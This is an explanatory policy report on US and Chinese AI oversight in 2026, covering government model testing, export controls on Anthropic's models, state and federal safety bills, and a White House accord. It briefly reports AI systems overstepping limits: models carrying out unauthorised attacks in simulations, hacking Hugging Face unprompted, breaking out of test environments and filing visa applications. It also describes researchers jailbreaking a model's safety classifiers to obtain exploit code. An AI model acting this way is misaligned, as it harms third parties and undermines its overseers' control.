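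Security agencies have resources that CAISI lacks, above all secret intelligence about what foreign states are building and how they attack. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations. The June executive order gave roles to the treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend critical systems such as power grids and hospitals. But the right people haven't always gotten access, even when AI security was a high priority. According to IFP, the infrastructure agency still didn't have Mythos weeks after its release.

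One drawback of this arrangement is secrecy. In June, Senator Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. In his press release, he argued that publication helps America stay competitive. CAISI and AISI still published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so any ban did not cover every Chinese model. If the US government publishes foreign models' weaknesses but not American ones', people will learn least about the models that American regulators have the most power to regulate. The administration has also refused to release details of its framework for reviewing new models.

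Governments also depend on the companies they examine. The government case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that British officials are exploring how to use frontier models to defend public networks. AISI also needs developers' permission to test their next models, and a company could respond to embarrassing findings by withholding access. There is little sign of that so far. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and OpenAI still gave it access to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. However, AISI's findings have not yet blocked a release or cost a developer much money, so nobody knows whether developers would keep cooperating if they did.

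### What would help

One proposal is to station government evaluators inside AI companies, as some bank supervisors are stationed inside banks. They could examine internal models, training plans and incident logs without waiting for a product launch. Anthropic's Dario Amodei used the banking comparison to support METR's presence at his company. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few people, has close social ties to AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic can take back. METR's November disagreement with Anthropic suggests that its reviewers are more independent than this implies, but Gyges is right that Anthropic can take back METR's authority, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

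Government evaluators could have legal rights and security clearances, but they might grow too close to the company. If they came from an intelligence agency, the state would also get an early look at new hacking tools, in addition to a safety check. Requiring evaluators to report to a civilian agency and publish at least their main conclusions would reduce that conflict of interest.

Private auditors can hire faster and pay more than a civil service, but they depend on the companies they audit. A law could reduce that dependence by having a public body choose the auditor and collect the fee. Several bills in Congress would expand CAISI or require outside audits. IFP also supports a foundation through which industry and charities could help fund work at NIST. That would bring in money quickly but make dependence on industry worse, unless donors had no influence over which models CAISI tests.

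Higher salaries would cost relatively little. Paying 20 senior researchers $200,000 each above the normal federal maximum would add $4 million a year in salary, about 5% of IFP's proposed budget. This pay would not match what the best-paid people earn at AI companies, but it might be enough for people who already want to do public work.

Public computing power would be of limited help. At the median price, all 12 GPT-6.2 Astra runs would have cost about $2,000, which is tiny compared with the five months of work spent building the range. IFP sets aside only 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing. Agencies do need some spare computing power, since AISI has found that models look more capable when testers allow them more of it. They also need secure machines for classified work and for running open-weight models. But however much computing power officials have, they can't test a closed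 model if its developer refuses, unless they have a legal right of access, which CAISI and AISI both lack.

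## What happens when national security law is used to regulate AI models?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Congress had given no agency the power to block the release of a dangerous model, and CAISI, which is part of the department, cannot hold one back.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government, the Pentagon. It would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and in February the two fell out over a contract for classified systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for such work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain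 risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

Procurement law provides that label for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic is an American company that wanted limits in a contract. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026), calls the Pentagon's use of the label "legally dubious". Anthropic and the Pentagon were still in court over it in August.

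The label restricts what the armed forces and their contractors may use in military work, so it could not keep a model from the public. But it made the government's later decisions about Anthropic harder to trust.

### A voluntary order

Officials began drafting Executive Order 14409 after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview in April. Trump postponed a stronger version in May and signed the order on June 2. The text in the Federal Register gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early government access to models. They also had to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the test is secret, a developer cannot tell on its own whether its model is covered, though it can ask. Officials and the developer would jointly choose which "trusted partners" get the model early. The order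 also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

The order's promise not to create a licence applies only to "this section", which contains the voluntary framework, so it does not affect export law. Trump also included the usual clause that the order creates no right anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company could not rely on the promise to resist a licence requirement under another law, and Anthropic faced such a requirement ten days after the order.

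### Eighteen days under export controls

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

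David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. An administration official gave a similar account in Axios' *Scoop* and said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence to export either model or to provide it to any foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because it could not reliably check its users' nationality, it switched both models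 off for everyone, including Americans.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that night, Anthropic said that Lutnick had given no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic later tested whether eight other models, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the exploit demonstration, and all eight could. If the Amazon report was all the government had, these tests are strong evidence that the bypass exposed nothing unique to Fable 5. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that NSA reviewers had also raised concerns.

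Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The permission covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On June 30 he removed the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

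Lutnick's June 30 letter also relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how Anthropic releases current and future models. Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back if the company broke those promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also announced that it would give officials more early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and provide computing power for the tests. Some of these measures extended work that was already under way. Still, after the 18-day shutdown, the government had commitments on future models that the executive order had only invited companies to make.

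### When is a prompt an export?

The U.S. Export Administration Regulations cover physical goods and technology such as designs and source code. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague who is not a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to China.

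Companies usually check published lists to find out whether they need a licence. BIS can also send an individual company an "is informed" letter, which tells it confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but until June 2026 the government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

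The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited in his letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. Section 744.22 of the regulations covers military-intelligence uses and users in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to every foreign national, so a Canadian hospital would also have needed a licence. He did not explain which military-intelligence use he had in mind. The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This provision fits Mythos 5 better, but Commerce still had to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

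Rozenshtein considers what the exported item could be. Model weights are the easiest case because they are plainly technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. A control on weights alone would mainly affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. A particular answer, such as working attack code, might count as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, but Lutnick's letter applied to the models as a whole rather than to any type of answer. Commerce would therefore have to argue that access to the model is itself an export.

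Harvard Law Review finds little support for that idea. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Like a cloud customer, a Fable 5 user sends a request and gets a result without seeing the weights or source code.

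Commerce's best reply is that access to a model allows distillation. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, with difficulty, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese developers have successfully distilled American models on a large scale. But even if distillation counts as a release, it is a better reason to limit bulk querying than to ban every foreign user.

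Congress may also have thought that existing law fell short. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. But legislators sometimes write bills only to clarify existing powers, and Rozenshtein considers the government's legal framework "facially plausible". Sanctions law, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services for Russia, would have been no easier to apply, because it exempts "informational materials".

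In a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, House members asked Commerce on June 18 to identify its legal authority for the controls and explain how it had evaluated the models. Five days later, the company Legion Legaltech sued in federal court in Washington, arguing that access to a model is not a release and that the models and their answers are informational materials. Commerce withdrew the controls within a week, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. The company can answer that Commerce has reserved the right to reimpose them. Until a court rules on whether Commerce has this power, officials can keep claiming it, and developers have to plan as if the claim is valid.

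### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. Instead, on June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it introduced the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. The administration approved a broad release on July 8.

OpenAI limited the launch of a strong cyber model without officials having to send a letter. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so that developers now treat a government request as an order. The timing supports this, since OpenAI changed its plans two weeks after Anthropic had to shut its models down. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to be careful with the model, but it described the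 limited launch as the government's idea.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August, about when the executive order required it, but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.) Any ban on sharing can't be complete, because OpenAI gave Britain's AISI an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Officials have a reason to keep the cyber tests secret, since detailed results could help attackers, but that is a much weaker reason to hide which officials decide, how long they may take, and what a developer can do if it disagrees.

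### A published rule on remote access to chips

In November, Commerce used export law more conventionally, in its rule on data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. The stated aim of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is to keep those companies from training or running advanced models that could support cyberattacks, espionage or weapons development.

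The licence is for the chips, which are physical goods, so the rule covers remote use without treating it as an export. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after receiving the chips, its owner or operator may need a licence. Officials will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts recommendation systems of the kind that online shops and social media companies use. Its text includes a warning that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

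None of this restricts a foreign user's access to an American model. The same rule deleted 4E091, an export classification for model weights that Morrison Foerster traces to the Biden administration's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the Diffusion Rule, and never enforced it. The classification would have given Commerce a firmer basis for controlling weights, though not for controlling ordinary use. Without it, an official who wants to restrict a particular model quickly will probably have to send another letter.

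### Speed, standards and appeal

The June letter and the November rule differ from each other almost as much as they differ from a licensing law. The last column of the table below describes what such a law could provide if Congress wrote one.

| | June letter to Anthropic | November chip rule | Licensing law for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours | Immediate once published | Slow to pass, but could include emergency powers |
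| Legal basis | Disputed, because access may not be an export | Stronger, because chips are goods | Explicit |
| Published criteria | None | Computing threshold and list of countries | Thresholds and required tests |
| Appeal | Negotiation, or a difficult lawsuit | Public comments until January 19, then much the same | Deadlines, written reasons and court review |
| Open-weight models | Little use once a developer has published the weights | Only limits the chips available to train or run them | Could require approval before publication |
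| Protection from political misuse | Very little | Same rule for all exporters, but discretion over licences | Depends on the regulator's independence |

Lawsuits are difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It is harder to argue that officials misread the evidence, which was Anthropic's main complaint.

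Open-weight models are a gap in all three columns. The regulations exempt software that its maker has widely published, and American export law doesn't cover weights that a Chinese company puts online. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the exploit demonstration that worried officials, and it stayed available throughout the 18 days. A licensing law could stop an American developer from publishing weights, but it couldn't recall a foreign model either.

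Export law also divides users by nationality, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Under the letter, an American criminal could use Fable 5 but a trusted British security researcher could not. The restriction worked as a general safety measure only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. Commerce also cannot use this power to stop American staff from training a model or using it inside the company, so it does little to prevent accidents or loss of control.

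### An emergency measure or a punishment?

Defenders of the June action say the government had no other quick way to deal with a serious danger. Sacks said the Amazon bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Defenders say officials asked first and used export controls only after the company refused. A new law would have taken months at best, while intruders could have used the bypass that weekend. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

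But the case for urgency depends on the evidence of danger, and officials did not explain the danger consistently. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix the bypass. The official who spoke to Axios wanted time to protect government systems, which would have been a reason to delay the model even if its safeguards were perfect. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited Anthropic's commitments and a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. If the government had published criteria, it would have had to say which of these mattered, and Anthropic would have known what it had to do.

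Critics suspect that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. According to Rozenshtein, the administration reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the occasion to boast of having "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building". But the administration restored both models within three weeks, which it had little reason to do if it mainly wanted to hurt the company. It also soon held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, though OpenAI got a request and a limited launch, while Anthropic got an order with penalties. That difference could reflect favouritism, or the fact that Anthropic had already released its model and, by the officials' account, refused to pause.

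The motive can't be determined from the public record, which is a problem with the method whatever the motive was. An administration could use the same secret powers to reward a friendly company. The Center for American Progress imagines officials approving the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out under an unpublished framework.

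Trump had postponed the May order because he did not want to slow American companies in their competition with China. Three weeks later, his administration cut off Fable 5 for all its customers. The loss of sales was temporary, but the letter also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the company's newest models for two weeks. Delaying a developer's internal work shortens a lead more than delaying a release does.

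The shutdown may also have made American AI look less reliable abroad. Two days after the letter, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "It is never a good idea to have one option," according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, would be an attractive back-up for some purposes. Customers can run open-weight models on their own machines, where no government can switch them off. But Leicht also thought the United States was too far ahead in chips and data centres for this to worry the administration much. These reactions came in the first few days and don't show that customers left. Foreign customers deciding whether to rely on an American model would still want to know what could make Washington shut it down, and the administration has kept that secret.

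## Has the United States moved towards binding safety rules?

Congress could replace confidential letters with a published law, but in 2025 its main AI debate was over whether to stop states from passing their own laws. By early December 2026, members had proposed three major bills that would let the federal government block dangerous models, but Congress had passed none of them. The binding rules written for frontier developers therefore still came from the states, mainly California and New York.

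### The campaign against state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters, including Ted Cruz in the Senate, argued that American developers could not follow fifty sets of rules and stay ahead of China. To satisfy the Senate's budget procedures, Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill.

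A senator could accept everything Cruz said about China and still vote with the 99 to remove the ban, because many opponents had other objections. Republican governors did not want Washington to overrule their states. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to keep state laws that protect children online and stop companies from imitating musicians' voices. She had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version, but when that deal collapsed the ban had no chance, so even Cruz voted to remove it.

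The administration and its allies tried again to get a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence bill, but failed. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the bill's AI provisions covered how the armed forces and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds. The order could not itself override state laws, because only Congress or a court can do that.

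### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

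New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version modelled on SB 53, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and a new state office to oversee developers.

Neither law lets an official block a model's release. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. By comparison, Anthropic spends $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. The laws probably have more effect by forcing companies to make public commitments, since California can fine a company for breaking its own framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks,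 even though the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

### What changed in 2026

In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal scholar Charlie Bullock (2026) dates the change in Washington to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. Until then, the administration had dealt with AI risks mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, much as SB 53 does. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the sponsors mentioned the executive order Trump had signed that week and said a national law should also keep America in the lead. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development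 for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but that it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the block on state laws.

In July, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. This incident affected legislation. On July 23, a bipartisan group introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the sponsors cited the hack. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a month later, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam asked for new language on containing models because of the same incident.

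More incidents followed. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and several whistleblowers' accounts as reasons for binding federal standards. In November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the SAFE AI Act and quoted Rep. Jacobs' complaint that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

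But some lawmakers were pushing for federal oversight before the incidents. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the kill-switch bill, but they drew it from the safety part of their June draft. The hack gave lawmakers a reason to add emergency powers to the existing plan.

The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" also led to a specific bill. In the letter, more than 1,100 people at AI companies asked the US government on July 28 to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the letter. The bill would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors. This would give officials information but would not slow developers down.

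In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Senator Adam Schiff, who later wrote the MONITOR Act, cited warnings from industry executives and the loss of control over "rogue collusive AI agents" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He also praised the suggestion to place independent monitors inside AI companies. The White House's motives are less clear. It reached an accord with AI companies in September and created a task force in October, but the timing alone does not show that either was a response to these calls.

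The effect of public opinion is also uncertain. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Since most people already held this view before Mythos and the hacks, it can't by itself explain why Congress became more active in 2026. A recent Transformer poll found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. Politicians in both parties seem to believe the issue matters. Transformer has published articles by Trahan, who wants Democrats to deliver safeguards before 2028, and by the Republican Nathaniel Moran, who wants safeguards that still let America move fast.

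Democrats won a majority in the November midterm elections, which they will take up in January. Two days after the vote, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that even Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was asking the new Congress for safety standards. The election improves the bills' chances but did not prompt them, since Trahan and Schiff had both been working on AI legislation for months. There is also no good evidence that AI decided the election.

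### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 has six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. It contained four commitments but no dates. On December 3 the White House published deadlines covering safety teams, outside auditors, technical controls and board reviews, which are set out in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

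| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

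These are modest steps. A company can meet the second one by signing a contract, because the audit itself has no deadline. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, and the board meeting is only an aim.

The companies agreed to the dates at a meeting with the SI Force. The force's 120 days began on October 15, when it adopted its charter, and end on February 12, 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the work is divided. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, oversee the accord. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, is building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The president's science advisers will write a report on cyber risks, biological and dual-use risks, and control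 of models. According to a White House account of the first meeting, members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but its pledges are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law and owes no fine. Still, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They did not name a penalty, but the June export controls on Anthropic showed that officials can impose one quickly.

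Two existing laws might also let governments act against a company that breaks its promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), run by Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's vice chairs, can act against deceptive business practices. It has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive and could try the same with a safety promise, though it would have to show that the promise misled customers about something that mattered to them. California could act more easily if a company copied its pledge into the framework it publishes under SB 53, the state law that the administration's allies tried to block. SB 53 could then make part of the White House accord enforceable.

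### Three bills compared

Congress was slow to act on AI for most of 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached a full House vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In early December, Jacobs and two colleagues released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act. The table relies mainly on Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *The strongest AI bills yet*.

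| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block | Yes, for dangerous models | Yes, and advanced models need approval before release | Yes, plus emergency orders to halt |
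| Limits on the rate of capability growth | None | None | CAISI can require them |
| Liability | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (July version) | No special rules reported | Developers answer for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties |
| State laws | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive |
| Starting date | None reported | None reported | Emergency powers almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months |

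The December bills differ most from earlier proposals in how they treat state laws. The June draft would have blocked some state laws for three years. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have given the government power over releases but also overridden state laws. None of the three December bills makes that trade. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. It suggests that demand for a single national rulebook has weakened considerably, at least among the people writing these bills.

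The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on disclosure and outside checks, and sets no binding federal safety standards. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the July version would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model, and large developers to report catastrophic risks to the government, including risks from internal use. The Commerce Department would license the organisations that check the very largest developers. The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. That would be a smaller change than it sounds, because the administration already runs what Conner calls a de facto licensing system, without published rules.

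Government testing, as in the SAFE AI Act, makes more sense when there are few companies to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a different proposal, which relied on private assessors. It argues that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of assessors. But it warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity, which is small.

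Limits on capability growth would affect the US lead over China more than any other provision in these bills, since they could slow training and internal research as well as sales. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make companies "specify" bounds on the growth of a model's capabilities, or on the inputs to its development, and then "adhere" to them. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use the bill to ban fully automated AI research. They may be right, but the wording they quote would also allow a weak regulator to accept whatever bounds a company proposes.

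The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay is a serious weakness. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028. The Senate's vote on state laws, Mythos, the Hugging Face hack and the accord all fell within the 18 months before December 2026. The emergency power would start much sooner, but an official who used it during the delay would have to judge a model without the system of tests and standards.

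None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to start again. Only the SAFE AI Act has formal support from both parties, and its one Republican backer is Celeste Maloy of Utah. Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act. Democrats will control the agenda, but they will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

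### Would Amodei's plan protect Anthropic?

In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article "AI leaders beg" (December 2026), a charge that Anthropic wants rules that suit it and burden its competitors.

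Some costs would weigh more on smaller companies. Suppose testing costs each developer $25 million a year, the figure Scott Alexander allowed for a large company. That is about 0.06% of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure, but 5% of revenue for a company that has just reached SB 53's $500 million threshold. Thresholds protect companies that fall below them, but a growing competitor takes on the full cost just as it becomes a threat to the leaders. Obernolte and Trahan tied the duties in the FRONTIER Act to spending on AI research. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, says this would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape".

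The 60-to-90-day wait helps Anthropic much less than this suggests. Its effect depends on what "much stronger" means. If it means stronger than a developer's own last model, every frontier company waits in turn and the leaders probably stay in the same order. If it means stronger than any model yet built, only the leading company waits, and its competitors catch up. A small company far from the frontier would not have to wait under the second definition, and could avoid waiting under the first by making smaller improvements. Chinese developers would not have to wait under either definition, which is a better objection to the plan than regulatory capture.

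A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October is better evidence for Sacks's view. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 counts as a catastrophe. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and the bill would override some state laws.

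Shakeel Hashim of Transformer criticised this draft from the opposite side to Sacks. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), he called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic, which makes the criticism more persuasive. However, a high bar for blocking models would protect every developer, including Anthropic's competitors. The draft looks more like an attempt to limit the government's power over Anthropic's products, which is understandable after June, than an attempt to shut out competitors.

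Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained proposals the company had been promoting since June. The November plan seems to go further, because it includes a power to block training and a mandatory waiting period. Lawmakers could adopt those parts without the company-paid evaluators. They could instead fund testing with a fee proportional to each developer's spending on training, so that the largest companies would pay the most.

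## How does China balance control and speed?

China has no general AI law, but its regulators have imposed binding national rules on AI services since 2022. These rules mainly control the content AI systems show the public. Guidance on catastrophic risk is newer and mostly voluntary. Officials expect companies to follow both the rules and the guidance and still catch up with their American rivals.

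### From filing to launch

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also censors the internet. Its first AI rules, in force since March 2022, cover the algorithms that recommend news and videos. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023. That July, the CAC issued the Interim Measures for generative AI jointly with the state planning agency, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries for education, science, industry and public security.

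The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, English translation in AGORA) require a company that offers a chatbot to people in mainland China to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A popular chatbot almost certainly does. The filing includes the company's own assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Angela Huyue Zhang, 2024) cites lawyers who found this assessment stricter and slower than the usual one for online services.

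A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, describes the test. The developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It can refuse no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones, evidently because regulators did not want developers to pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything.

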